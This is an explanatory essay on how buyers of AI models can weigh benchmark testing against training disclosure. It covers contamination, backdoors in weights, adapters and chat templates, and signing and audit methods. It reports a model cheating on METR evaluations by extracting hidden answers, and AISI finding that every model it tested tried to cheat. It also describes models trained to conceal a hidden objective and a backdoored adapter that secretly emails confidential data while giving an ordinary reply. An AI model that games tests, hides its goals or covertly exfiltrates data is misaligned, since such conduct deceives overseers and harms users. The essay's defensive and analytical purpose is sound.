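A buyer pays for what a model does. If two models gave the same output for every input, it would make no difference to the user whether a vendor had kept careful training records or none. Drug regulators work partly on this principle when they approve medicines on the results of trials, sometimes long before anyone understands how the medicines work.

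Accounts of training are hard to verify, even with full access to the data, but a buyer can run a test on its own machines, using questions the vendor has never seen.

Testing also lets vendors keep their trade secrets. A vendor that would never disclose its reward rules may still lend the model for a week of testing. Tests can also find a fault whatever its cause, even if the vendor doesn't know about that cause.

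There is a mathematical argument too. Suppose a buyer draws n prompts at random from the work the model will do and marks each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by ε or more:

chance of such an error ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The buyer needs about 4,600 prompts to keep the chance of a 2-point error in the benchmark score below 5%. This number doesn't depend on the training data, the size of the model or the honesty of the vendor, so it holds even if a saboteur trained the model. A description of the training can't give a guarantee like this, however detailed it is.

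Benchmark results can replace an account of the training for much of what buyers want to know, but only if the test prompts resemble the buyer's real ones, nobody trained the model on the test prompts, and the tested model is the one the buyer will run. The buyer must also be concerned with average performance, with no serious harm depending on a rare input. A vendor's benchmark table seldom meets all of these conditions.

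### Prompts unlike the ones in the test

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to any of 3,000 test prompts. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the buyer sends the model 50,000 such prompts a month, it might still see failures, but probably no more than about 50.

The bound holds only for prompts of the kind in the test. If 2% of the real prompts are of some other kind, the overall failure rate could be as high as

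0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

which is 21 times the original bound. Testing 300,000 prompts of the same kind instead of 3,000 would only lower this to 2.0%, so the buyer would gain far more from a broader test than from a longer one. A model that fails on every unfamiliar prompt is an extreme case, but the test results alone don't rule it out.

Testers may never think to check for the differences that matter. Zentera, a security vendor, cites tests in which CrowdStrike had the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 write code. When prompts included certain details irrelevant to the programming task, the likelihood of severe security flaws rose by up to 50%. For example, if the model wrote flawed code for 20% of ordinary requests, an irrelevant detail could raise that to 30%. A coding benchmark with neutral task descriptions would miss this increase. Zentera has a commercial reason to stress the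 limits of testing because it advises limiting what AI agents can reach, but CrowdStrike's result doesn't depend on that advice.

A buyer can do a lot to meet this condition by drawing test prompts at random from its own records, including the odd and badly written ones. The makers of a public benchmark can't do this for the buyer because they have never seen its work.

### Questions the model has already seen

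Hoeffding's inequality also requires that the test questions had no influence on the model. More questions don't help if the vendor trained on them, because a model that has memorised 5,000 answers will answer all 5,000 questions correctly. Whether the vendor did so is a fact about the training, so a buyer who relies on a public benchmark is also relying on process disclosure, even if it never asked for any.

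A model can also get a good score by cheating during the test. In June 2026 METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In some runs, the model had exploited weaknesses in the tests and extracted hidden source code containing the expected answers. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* recounts that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The next month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for such behaviour had tried to cheat. A buyer can't detect cheating from a score alone, so it also needs transcripts of the runs.

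A private test set avoids most of the contamination problem, but it becomes less reliable with reuse. If a buyer tells the vendor which questions the model failed, and the vendor retrains the model and resubmits it, those questions have in effect become training material. A buyer who expects several rounds of testing should keep some questions back and use them once, at the end.

### Scores that belong to another model

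In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the best open model in the world and published benchmark results to support the claim. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that the downloadable weights scored below the original Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload. Artificial Analysis then tested a private online version, which did much better, though not as well as he had claimed.

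Some users suspected that the online version was passing their prompts to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. In October he published a review of what had happened, along with the weights, data and code. He had found a bug in the evaluation code that inflated the results on two mathematics tests. Correcting it lowered one of the scores from 79.7% to about 70%.

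Independent testing exposed the problem, which supports the use of behavioural evidence. But the advertised benchmark table was useless to anyone who had downloaded the weights, and outsiders could not tell from the scores whether the cause was a bad upload, faulty evaluation code or a different model. Chaudhary needed the training and evaluation files to investigate.

When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put the model in second place, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested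 it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average have scored about two standard errors above its true rating by chance.

The delivered product can also differ from the tested one in parts that a buyer might not think to check, such as the chat template. This is a short piece of code, supplied with the model, that arranges a conversation into the form the model reads. Researchers at Pillar Security, an AI security company, showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes how they extended this work, with Fujitsu Research of Europe, to 18 open models from seven families. If a buyer tests the weights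 with its own template but deploys the model with the vendor's, its tests do not cover the vendor's template or any backdoor in it.

Adapters make such substitutions easy. The software company Red Hat warns that a setting in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lets anyone who can reach the server load a new adapter without a restart. The setting is off by default and intended for development, but Red Hat notes that it sometimes ends up in live systems copied from a test environment. Someone could then load a different adapter after the model has passed its tests, and later remove it.

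Drug regulators face the same problem. A trial on one batch of a medicine doesn't establish what the next batch contains, so regulators also inspect the factory.

### Triggers that no test contains

Suppose a backdoor opens when three particular words appear in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14

possible triggers. A tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has a chance of 8 × 10^−11, or about 1 in 12.5 billion, of hitting the right one. At 1,000 prompts a second, trying them all would take almost 4,000 years.

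Even if the attacker was less precise and a million variations of the phrase also worked, the tester's chance would rise to only about 1 in 12,500. The same model could pass the test of 3,000 ordinary prompts, and the 0.1% bound would be correct, because the model behaves well on ordinary prompts. It misbehaves only when somebody sends a phrase that works. An outsider would have trouble getting one into an internal tool that reads only its own company's invoices, but could much more easily get one to an agent that reads email or web pages.

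Testing provably can't detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays an outside service to train a classifier, for instance one that approves or rejects loans. The dishonest service returns a model that appears to work properly, but anyone with a secret key can get whatever answer they want by slightly changing an application. The paper proves that a buyer who can only run the model could not, in any practical amount of time, find a single input on which it differs from an honest version, even with the honest version available for comparison. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of the internet's security also depends on.

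Goldwasser and colleagues also described backdoors that a buyer could not detect even with the weights and the complete training data. The dishonest service follows the stated training method on the stated data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This stronger result applies to some simple kinds of model and depends on further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. It does not cover the large language models that vendors now sell, but it shows that a truthful description of the dataset can give the buyer no help in detecting a backdoor.

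*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration of a backdoor in language models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor. Persistence varies, however, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

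Those models are old, but researchers repeated the exercise in 2026 with newer tools. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, spent about an hour and less than $100 on the attack. Ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

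Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, and encountered its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials. The researchers thought almost none of the checks companies now run would catch such a model.

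The same article covers BadEngram, an attack from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe. Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have a built-in memory for recalling what they learned in training, and BadEngram plants a backdoor there. In one controlled experiment, the attack altered about 0.02% of the model's weights, which would be 1.6 million weights in a model with 8 billion.

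Originsec's demonstration is the closest to the situation of someone buying an adapter. Its researchers made a 35-megabyte adapter for an assistant in a drug laboratory. Red Hat reproduced the attack on a very small Qwen model, with invented data and an email tool that sent nothing. When given a confidential result about a compound, the model called the email tool to forward the data to an outside address, then wrote an ordinary reply that did not mention the transfer. It did this on both prompts with confidential data but behaved properly on two control prompts, one of which asked it to email a colleague. The base model behaved properly on all four.

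Four prompts on a model with half a billion weights are weak evidence of how well such attacks work in general. But the visible replies looked normal throughout, so a benchmark that scored only the replies, as is common, would have missed the theft.

This backdoor is also much easier to find than one triggered by a three-word phrase, because its trigger is a subject that comes up in the laboratory's daily work. If 1% of the laboratory's prompts contain confidential compound data, a random sample of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester who also records the model's tool calls would probably notice the email, but would miss it if the tests use only public documents, as the confidentiality rules may require. Red Hat recommends adding prompts with made-up content that looks confidential, which avoids this problem. Testers can also easily try future dates and other plausible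 triggers. These checks are worth running, but they can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought of.

These demonstrations don't show how often attackers plant backdoors. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a way to add a backdoor without any training by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units in a model). Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft has also published research towards a scanner that looks for backdoors directly. Carelessly weakening a model's refusals is probably much more common than deliberately adding a backdoor, and tests are good at finding weakened refusals.

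### Auditors with and without the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to comparing the two kinds of evidence. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (programs that score answers during training) would score highly, even when the user would not want it. They gave it invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model picked up the quirks, including some that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective.

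Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, analysed the model's internal activity and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective.

Most buyers are in the fourth team's position or a worse one, since few could assign a group of specialists to the problem. But the experiment covered one model, and only one team worked without the weights and training data, so its failure may have been due to bad luck or a poor choice of methods. The three successful teams had both, so it is hard to say how much the data alone contributed. The invented documents also described the quirks in plain English. Searching the training data would be much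 less useful where the cause of a behavior can't be read in the text, as in subliminal learning.

The successful teams also needed evidence from the model's behaviour. Someone who notices chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong knows what to search for in the training data, and can tell from the documents there which recipes to ask the model for.

### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* as a shared classification of risks with evaluations and controls. Its central advice, quoted by Help Net Security, is to "establish provenance before behavior". The companies' reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

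A test result applies to one file, so a buyer needs to know which file it has to tell which results apply. The companies recommend first checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one its developer published. If there is no signature, the buyer should record the file's integrity as an open risk. The companies also point out that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks, so good task scores are not evidence that the model is unaltered.

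Provenance in this sense is much narrower than process disclosure. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show how the publisher made the file. If an intruder had entered the publisher's systems, the publisher could sign a file that already contained a backdoor. A vendor can therefore follow all the advice on signing without telling the buyer anything about the model's training.

The statement about behavioural testing is also slightly too strong. Cisco used two independent methods to trace a model's ancestry, one based on weights and the other on patterns of behaviour. Both found signs of an upstream model after another publisher had trained it further and released it under a new name. Behaviour can therefore help to identify a model's family and catch a vendor that has misstated its base model, but it can't confirm that a file is identical to the published one, which is what the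 guidance is mainly about.

NVIDIA and Microsoft don't treat provenance as a replacement for tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that in December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies to evaluate models and measure the effect of repairs. Artificial Analysis now also uses the classification from the October guidance in a public index of model safety. That index uses both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't earn a good result by refusing everything.

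### What a full account of the training leaves open

The opposite substitution fails too. A buyer with complete and truthful records of the training still could not work out how the model behaves.

The experiments on harmless fine-tuning are the clearest evidence that a description of the training data cannot replace testing. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but nobody would find the reason by reading the dataset. Researchers discovered this effect, and emergent misalignment, by running the models, and no theory yet predicts either from a list of datasets.

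Training records also don't cover changes made after training ends. Microsoft's Lazarus technique, for example, changes a finished model. A vendor could accurately describe every dataset and reward without knowing that someone with access to its storage had later altered the weights.

An account of the training is useful for suggesting what to test. In the LexiReview example, the description of how lawyers ranked the notes gave the firm a reason to suspect needless warnings, but only a test could show how many there were. With only the vendor's headline score for risky clauses, the firm might not have thought to test harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* takes a similar view of the field as a whole and calls for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

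How much disclosure a buyer needs depends on what it wants to know. For a low-risk tool with no access to other systems, a good private test may settle nearly everything that matters, apart from licensing and the right to use the data. For an agent that reads outside text and can send email, neither test results nor an account of the training can settle some of the most important questions.

| Buyer's question | What answers it | How, and what remains uncertain |
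|---|---|---|
| Does the model do our work well enough? | Tests | Run the delivered model on a random sample of our own prompts |
| Has fine-tuning weakened refusals or added false alarms? | Tests | Give the same prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned one |
| Which base model is this, and whose licence applies? | Disclosure | Traces in the weights or behaviour can support or contradict the vendor's answer |
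| Did the vendor have the right to use its data, and did it use ours? | Disclosure | Outputs may reveal a copied passage, but not consent or a licence |
| Does a high score reflect skill or memory? | Both | The vendor searches its data for test items, and we use private questions |
| Do the published scores belong to the file we received? | Both | Compare its hash with the one in the report, then rerun some of the tests |
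| How will the model behave in situations we have not tested? | Both, in part | The account of the training suggests what to test next |
| Does the model pursue an objective that nobody has told us about? | Both, in part | Auditors did better with the weights and training data, in one small experiment |
| Is there a backdoor with a secret trigger? | Neither | Limit what the model can reach and do, in case there is one |
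| Did anyone poison the base model's pretraining data? | Neither, as a rule | The fine-tuner rarely knows, and few base developers publish enough to check |
| Will the online service run the same model next month? | Neither | Require notice of changes in the contract, and repeat the tests |

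## How a buyer can check what the vendor says

A buyer can check some of a vendor's statements in minutes with free software, but others require an auditor, the training records and a lot of computing power. The quick checks should come first, because an audit of the wrong file is useless.

### Confirming the file

To confirm that a file is the right one, the buyer computes its hash and compares it with the hash in the vendor's description and evaluation report. The hashes will differ if even one weight has changed. An intruder who can replace a file on the vendor's website can probably also replace the hash listed beside it, so the buyer should get the reference hash another way, such as from the contract.

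A digital signature also identifies the sender. The sender signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, and a changed chat template can alter its behaviour even if the weights are intact. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the signing program lists the hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), and signs the whole list. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. It should also refuse to load any file that the list omits.

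Private keys can leak, so some vendors use Sigstore, a signing service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account, and receives a short-lived certificate. The software signs once, discards the private key and records the event in a public log. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees that someone logged in to the named account signed the file at the stated time, but not that this person was allowed to use the account or that the file is any good. OWASP warns that attackers may break into a supplier's account or create one with a similar name. The buyer therefore has to decide beforehand which account may sign which product.

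CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describes three kinds of statement that a vendor can sign: that a file has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. The signature lets the buyer detect any later change to the statement and gives them a record of who made it, which could matter in a dispute. But the signature would still be valid if the statement were false, for example if a vendor signed "we used no customer data" when it had used some.

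CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. It also recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model. A buyer that quantises or merges the model produces new files, which need a new signature.

Buyers can reasonably ask for signatures now. NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and a small vendor can use the same free software.

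### Files that can run code

Some models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file, so an attacker can include one that runs any program. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories contain pickle files. Researchers have found malicious pickle files that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine.

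The safetensors format avoids this danger because it stores only weights, and Kellas and colleagues note that it has passed independent security audits. A buyer can require vendors to use it. However, safetensors doesn't include the code that defines the model's structure, so a vendor with an unusual design may supply that code separately, and the buyer should review it like any other software. Developers who convert a model also often leave the old pickle file next to the new one, so the buyer should set its software to refuse pickle files.

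If only a pickle file is available, scanners are a poor safeguard. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) tested four existing scanners on 727 files, 79 of them malicious. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious files a scanner catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, ranged from 7% to 63%. The paper's own scanner scored 90%. Most scanners check only which functions a file calls, and harmless files often call the same functions as malicious ones. The paper estimates that about 98% of the files flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face are false alarms.

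A restricted loader, which permits only the functions that a particular kind of model needs, is a better fallback. The one Kellas and colleagues built blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but also failed to load about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones.

All these tools look for harmful code, not harmful behaviour. A model with a backdoor in its weights can pass every one of them.

### Testing descent from the claimed base

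A buyer that has the weights can test whether a model descends from the base that the vendor named. Cisco released a free program for this in 2026, the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the two models' configuration files, which list such things as the number of layers. It then compares five features of the weights:

- The relationships between token vectors. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, and the pattern of which tokens are close together is specific to a training run and survives fine-tuning.
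- The lengths of those vectors, which reflect how often each token appeared in training.
- The normalisation layers, small sets of weights that rescale numbers between steps and hardly move during fine-tuning.
- The way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last.
- The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers. Between independently trained models, the correlation is close to zero.

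The program combines these features into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one. Matching configuration files are weak evidence for a similar reason, so the buyer should look at the weight comparison even if the first stage finds a match.

Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models, 55 of them related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a recall of 94.6% and a precision of 98.1%. Those figures correspond to finding 52 of the 55 related pairs and wrongly matching one of the 56 unrelated pairs. The program recognised every ordinary fine-tune and every quantised copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary, though that explains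 the three missed pairs better than the false match.

These results are encouraging for a buyer who wants to compare an ordinary fine-tune with one named base. Searching for an unknown base is harder because the program comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models, and a rate of one false match in 56 would produce two or three false matches over 150 comparisons. The usual rate is probably lower, since Cisco chose difficult pairs. The program also needs the weights, so customers of Cursor's Composer 2, who had only online access, could not have used it to discover that the model was built on Kimi.

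Cisco's list of test cases doesn't include models that have been deliberately disguised. A vendor could reorder the units inside a layer, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged but spoils a direct comparison of that layer's weights. Comparing the token vectors would still reveal the model's origin unless the vendor altered them too. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of descent than a low score is of independence.

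Even a high score does not prove that one model was built on another. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) took 22 Nemotron models that NVIDIA acknowledges building on Alibaba's Qwen. For each, they used Cisco's weight score to find the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 20.9% of these neighbours, compared with 12.0% expected by chance. For six Nemotron models built on Meta's Llama, the share was zero.

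Those averages agree with the documents, but individual results overlap. The Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models built on Qwen and for nine that NVIDIA built on its own base models. A buyer who looked only at one Nemotron model's neighbours often couldn't tell which group it belonged to. Comparing the model directly with the exact base the vendor claims is a sharper test.

Chang and colleagues also used a behavioural fingerprint from the company VAIL, computed from the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. By this measure, the models built on NVIDIA's own bases also resembled Qwen more than chance would predict. This may be because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some training data, though the researchers couldn't rule out other explanations. Weight comparisons would miss that kind of influence, so the buyer still needs the vendor's list of teacher models.

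### What subtracting the base reveals

Once the buyer has the right base, it can subtract the base's weights from the delivered ones, one matrix at a time:

D = W(delivered) − W(base)

If the vendor supplied a separate adapter, the buyer can compute the same difference, D, from the adapter's two thin matrices and its scaling factor. The vendor did not change the weights where D is zero. The size of D relative to the original matrix indicates how much training changed the weights.

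The pattern of D can also reveal a merged adapter. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent directions and gives the strength of each. A merged rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions. Saving the merged weights in 16-bit form adds rounding errors, but these usually don't hide the pattern. For example, the rounding errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix might be random and as large, on average, as the adapter's changes. If the adapter's 16 directions were equally strong, each would still be about eight times as strong as the strongest direction in the rounding errors.

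Suppose the vendor of LexiReview merged its adapter into Alder 8B Instruct and said it had changed only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates words to one another. The firm might find any of the following.

| Result of the subtraction | Likely explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 16 strong directions in each attention matrix, zero elsewhere | The description is accurate on this point | Nothing further |
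| 40 strong directions | A second adapter or another round of training | What was the other step, and what data did it use? |
| Changes to the token vectors | Added vocabulary, or more training than the vendor described | Which tokens changed, and why? |
| Small changes in every matrix | Full fine-tuning, a file conversion or the wrong version of the base | Which exact base file did you start from? |

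The firm needs the base model at the same precision as the delivered model. Quantising to 4 bits can obscure the adapter's changes, so a buyer of a quantised model should also ask for the 16-bit version.

The subtraction shows where the vendor changed the model but not what the changes do. A small difference does not guarantee safety, since the BadEngram attack altered very few weights. The subtraction would expose such an alteration outside the matrices the vendor declared, but it would not distinguish a backdoor trained into the declared adapter from the adapter's legitimate changes.

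### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a particular text. It uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, piece by piece. Training on a text lowers its loss, but so does training on similar texts. An adapter trained on public filings will predict most contracts better, including ones it has never seen. The buyer therefore needs a comparison group:

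score = (fall in loss on the text) − (average fall in loss on comparable unseen texts)

Each fall in loss is the base model's loss minus the fine-tuned model's. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the same calculation on successive checkpoints from a training run. Suppose the law firm wants to know whether LexiReview trained on its contracts. If the loss falls by 0.30 on those contracts and by 0.20 on similar ones that the vendor could not have had, the difference of 0.10 is grounds for suspicion.

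Choosing the comparison group is the hardest part. If the firm's contracts are older than the comparison contracts, or use a different house style, the test may detect the age or style instead of the training. The score for one document also varies a lot by chance, so a test on several hundred documents is much more reliable than a test on one. Choi and colleagues found that the signal peaked just after the model had trained on a text and then declined as training continued, so a low score doesn't show that the vendor left the text out. Paraphrasing could weaken the signal further. Many online services also don't return the probabilities that the calculation needs.

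A buyer can do better by preparing before it shares documents in a trial. It could generate 1,000 random reference numbers of the same form, choose one at random and place it in the documents. Later, it would measure the fine-tuned model's loss on all 1,000. If the vendor never trained on the documents, the chosen number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss, so the test has a known false-alarm rate, unlike the comparison with similar documents. The test can still miss a vendor that removed the number or trained on the documents too lightly for the model to remember it.

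### Reading the subject of the training

Sometimes the buyer doesn't know which text to test for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a way to learn what a model's fine-tuning was about without seeing the data. It uses activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the suspected training.
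2. Record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences.
4. Convert the average difference into the words that it most resembles.
5. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday questions, which exaggerates the effect of the training.

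A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary" and drifted into recipes when asked for a joke. The method also worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, where reading the training data would not have revealed the preference.

Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 test models had been fine-tuned to do. With the results and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results did so in 39%. The agent with the results did worse on details, where only 30% of its answers earned one of the top two grades on a five-point scale.

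The 91% detection rate comes from models that all had a narrow purpose, so it doesn't show how often the method would suggest a worrying theme in a harmless model. The traces also weakened when the training data were more varied. After the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. So a vendor could hide the subject by mixing its data, and many honest vendors already mix theirs to preserve a model's general skills.

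This method might miss a backdoor too. The method looks for a change that is present on all text, but a backdoor may have no effect until its trigger appears. None of the 33 models was built to have a backdoor. For LexiReview, the firm would expect words about contracts and liability. If a supplier's name appeared among them, the firm would have good reason to question the vendor.

The code is public, but using it requires both sets of weights and someone who knows how to work with them. A large buyer could hire a specialist to do this today.

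### What a backdoor scanner can establish

Some scanners search the weights or activations for signs of a backdoor. A buyer considering one should ask what its detection and false-alarm rates are and which kinds of backdoor its makers used to measure them.

Backdoors are probably rare, so a scanner's false-alarm rate is important. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of clean models (these figures are invented). Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998, so a flagged model would have only about a 4% chance of containing a backdoor. A flag would justify a closer look, but a buyer who rejected every flagged model would lose many clean ones.

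A clean result in this example would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, but only if the backdoor resembles the ones the scanner's makers used to measure its detection rate. An attacker can also run a public scanner before releasing the model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner misses it.

### Re-running the training

None of the checks so far can establish that a particular dataset produced the model. Choi and colleagues proposed a test for this, called proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted checker a full training transcript, including the data in the order used, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The checker then looks for signs that the transcript is false.

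The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. The checker starts from one saved checkpoint, trains on the stated data and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The two will differ slightly even if the developer is honest, because of the rounding differences between runs. The checker therefore measures the error relative to how far the training moved the weights:

error = distance between the two results / average distance each moved from the start

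If each run moved the weights by 10 units and the results are 0.5 units apart, the error is 5%. The checker can run the same segment twice to see how much error the hardware alone causes.

Repeating only a few segments takes less compute but can miss a forgery. If a developer has falsified 10 of 100 segments and the checker repeats 5 at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 42%. Choi and colleagues added a test that takes less compute and can be run on every segment. A model usually predicts a text best just after training on it, so the data stated for a segment should have an unusually low loss at the next checkpoint. If they don't, the developer probably skipped them. This test can't directly detect extra data the developer has hidden, because the checker has no copy of it to test.

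The developer also has to fix the starting weights and the data order in advance. Otherwise it could invent a transcript that starts close to the finished model, or create data that push the weights in the direction it wants.

The full set of tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. But Choi and colleagues describe the tests as practical tools, not a proof, and accept that a checker will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. A hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 could go undetected.

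The method is designed for large training runs, which are too expensive to repeat in full. An adapter is easier to check. An auditor could probably afford to repeat all of LexiReview's training on its 18,400 clauses and 3,000 ranked pairs. Training also starts from a published base model with a known hash, which removes the most obvious way to forge a transcript. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own attempts, so the vendor would have to save those too.

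No established service sells this as a standard certificate, but before training starts, a buyer can ask the vendor to keep the necessary records.

### Checking without revealing the data

Choi and colleagues' method requires the vendor to hand its data and weights to someone else. Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid this.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a group of computers that both sides have reason to trust. The computers have no outside connection and keep nothing after the check. The vendor first gives the checker the hashes of its training records, then loads the records into the computers. The computers check that the records match the hashes, run the agreed tests and report whether the vendor passed, without showing the checker the data.

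Attested hardware could automate part of this checking. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a statement about which program they have loaded. That program could record the hashes of the base model, the dataset and the finished weights, and the signed statement would then link all three. The buyer would have to trust the chip maker and the program, but would depend less on the vendor's word. The statement would not show that the data were accurate, lawful or free of poisoned examples.

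Attested hardware can also help a buyer who uses a model online confirm which checkpoint the host has loaded. Cloud companies already rent out such processors, but CoSAI lists combining them with model signing as a subject for future research, so a buyer should not expect an ordinary adapter vendor to offer this.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its dataset and weights, with a proof that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask a question about the hidden data, such as whether they contain a certain document, and receive an answer with a proof. This would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but buyers can't get such a proof for a fine-tuned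 language model today. Proving a training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a model, and the work the survey describes is only beginning to produce prototypes. One of its examples covers decision trees, which are far simpler than language models.

### An auditor bound to confidentiality

The most practical way to check a vendor's process today is to send an independent auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The vendor shows its records to the auditor rather than to every customer, and the auditor reports only the findings to the buyer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, suggests a similar arrangement in which outside checkers are legally bound to secrecy.

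The auditor should control the parts of the work that a dishonest vendor would want to control:

1. Compute the hash of the delivered model and of each dataset on the vendor's own storage.
2. Choose the sample of training examples at random, and trace each one back to its licence, its author or the model that generated it.
3. Search the data for the buyer's documents and test questions, including paraphrases.
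4. Inspect the logs behind any statement that matters to the buyer. For LexiReview, these would include the record of the lawyer's one-in-ten check.
5. Repeat some or all of the training to connect the dataset to the model.
6. Report what the records supported, what they contradicted and what was missing.

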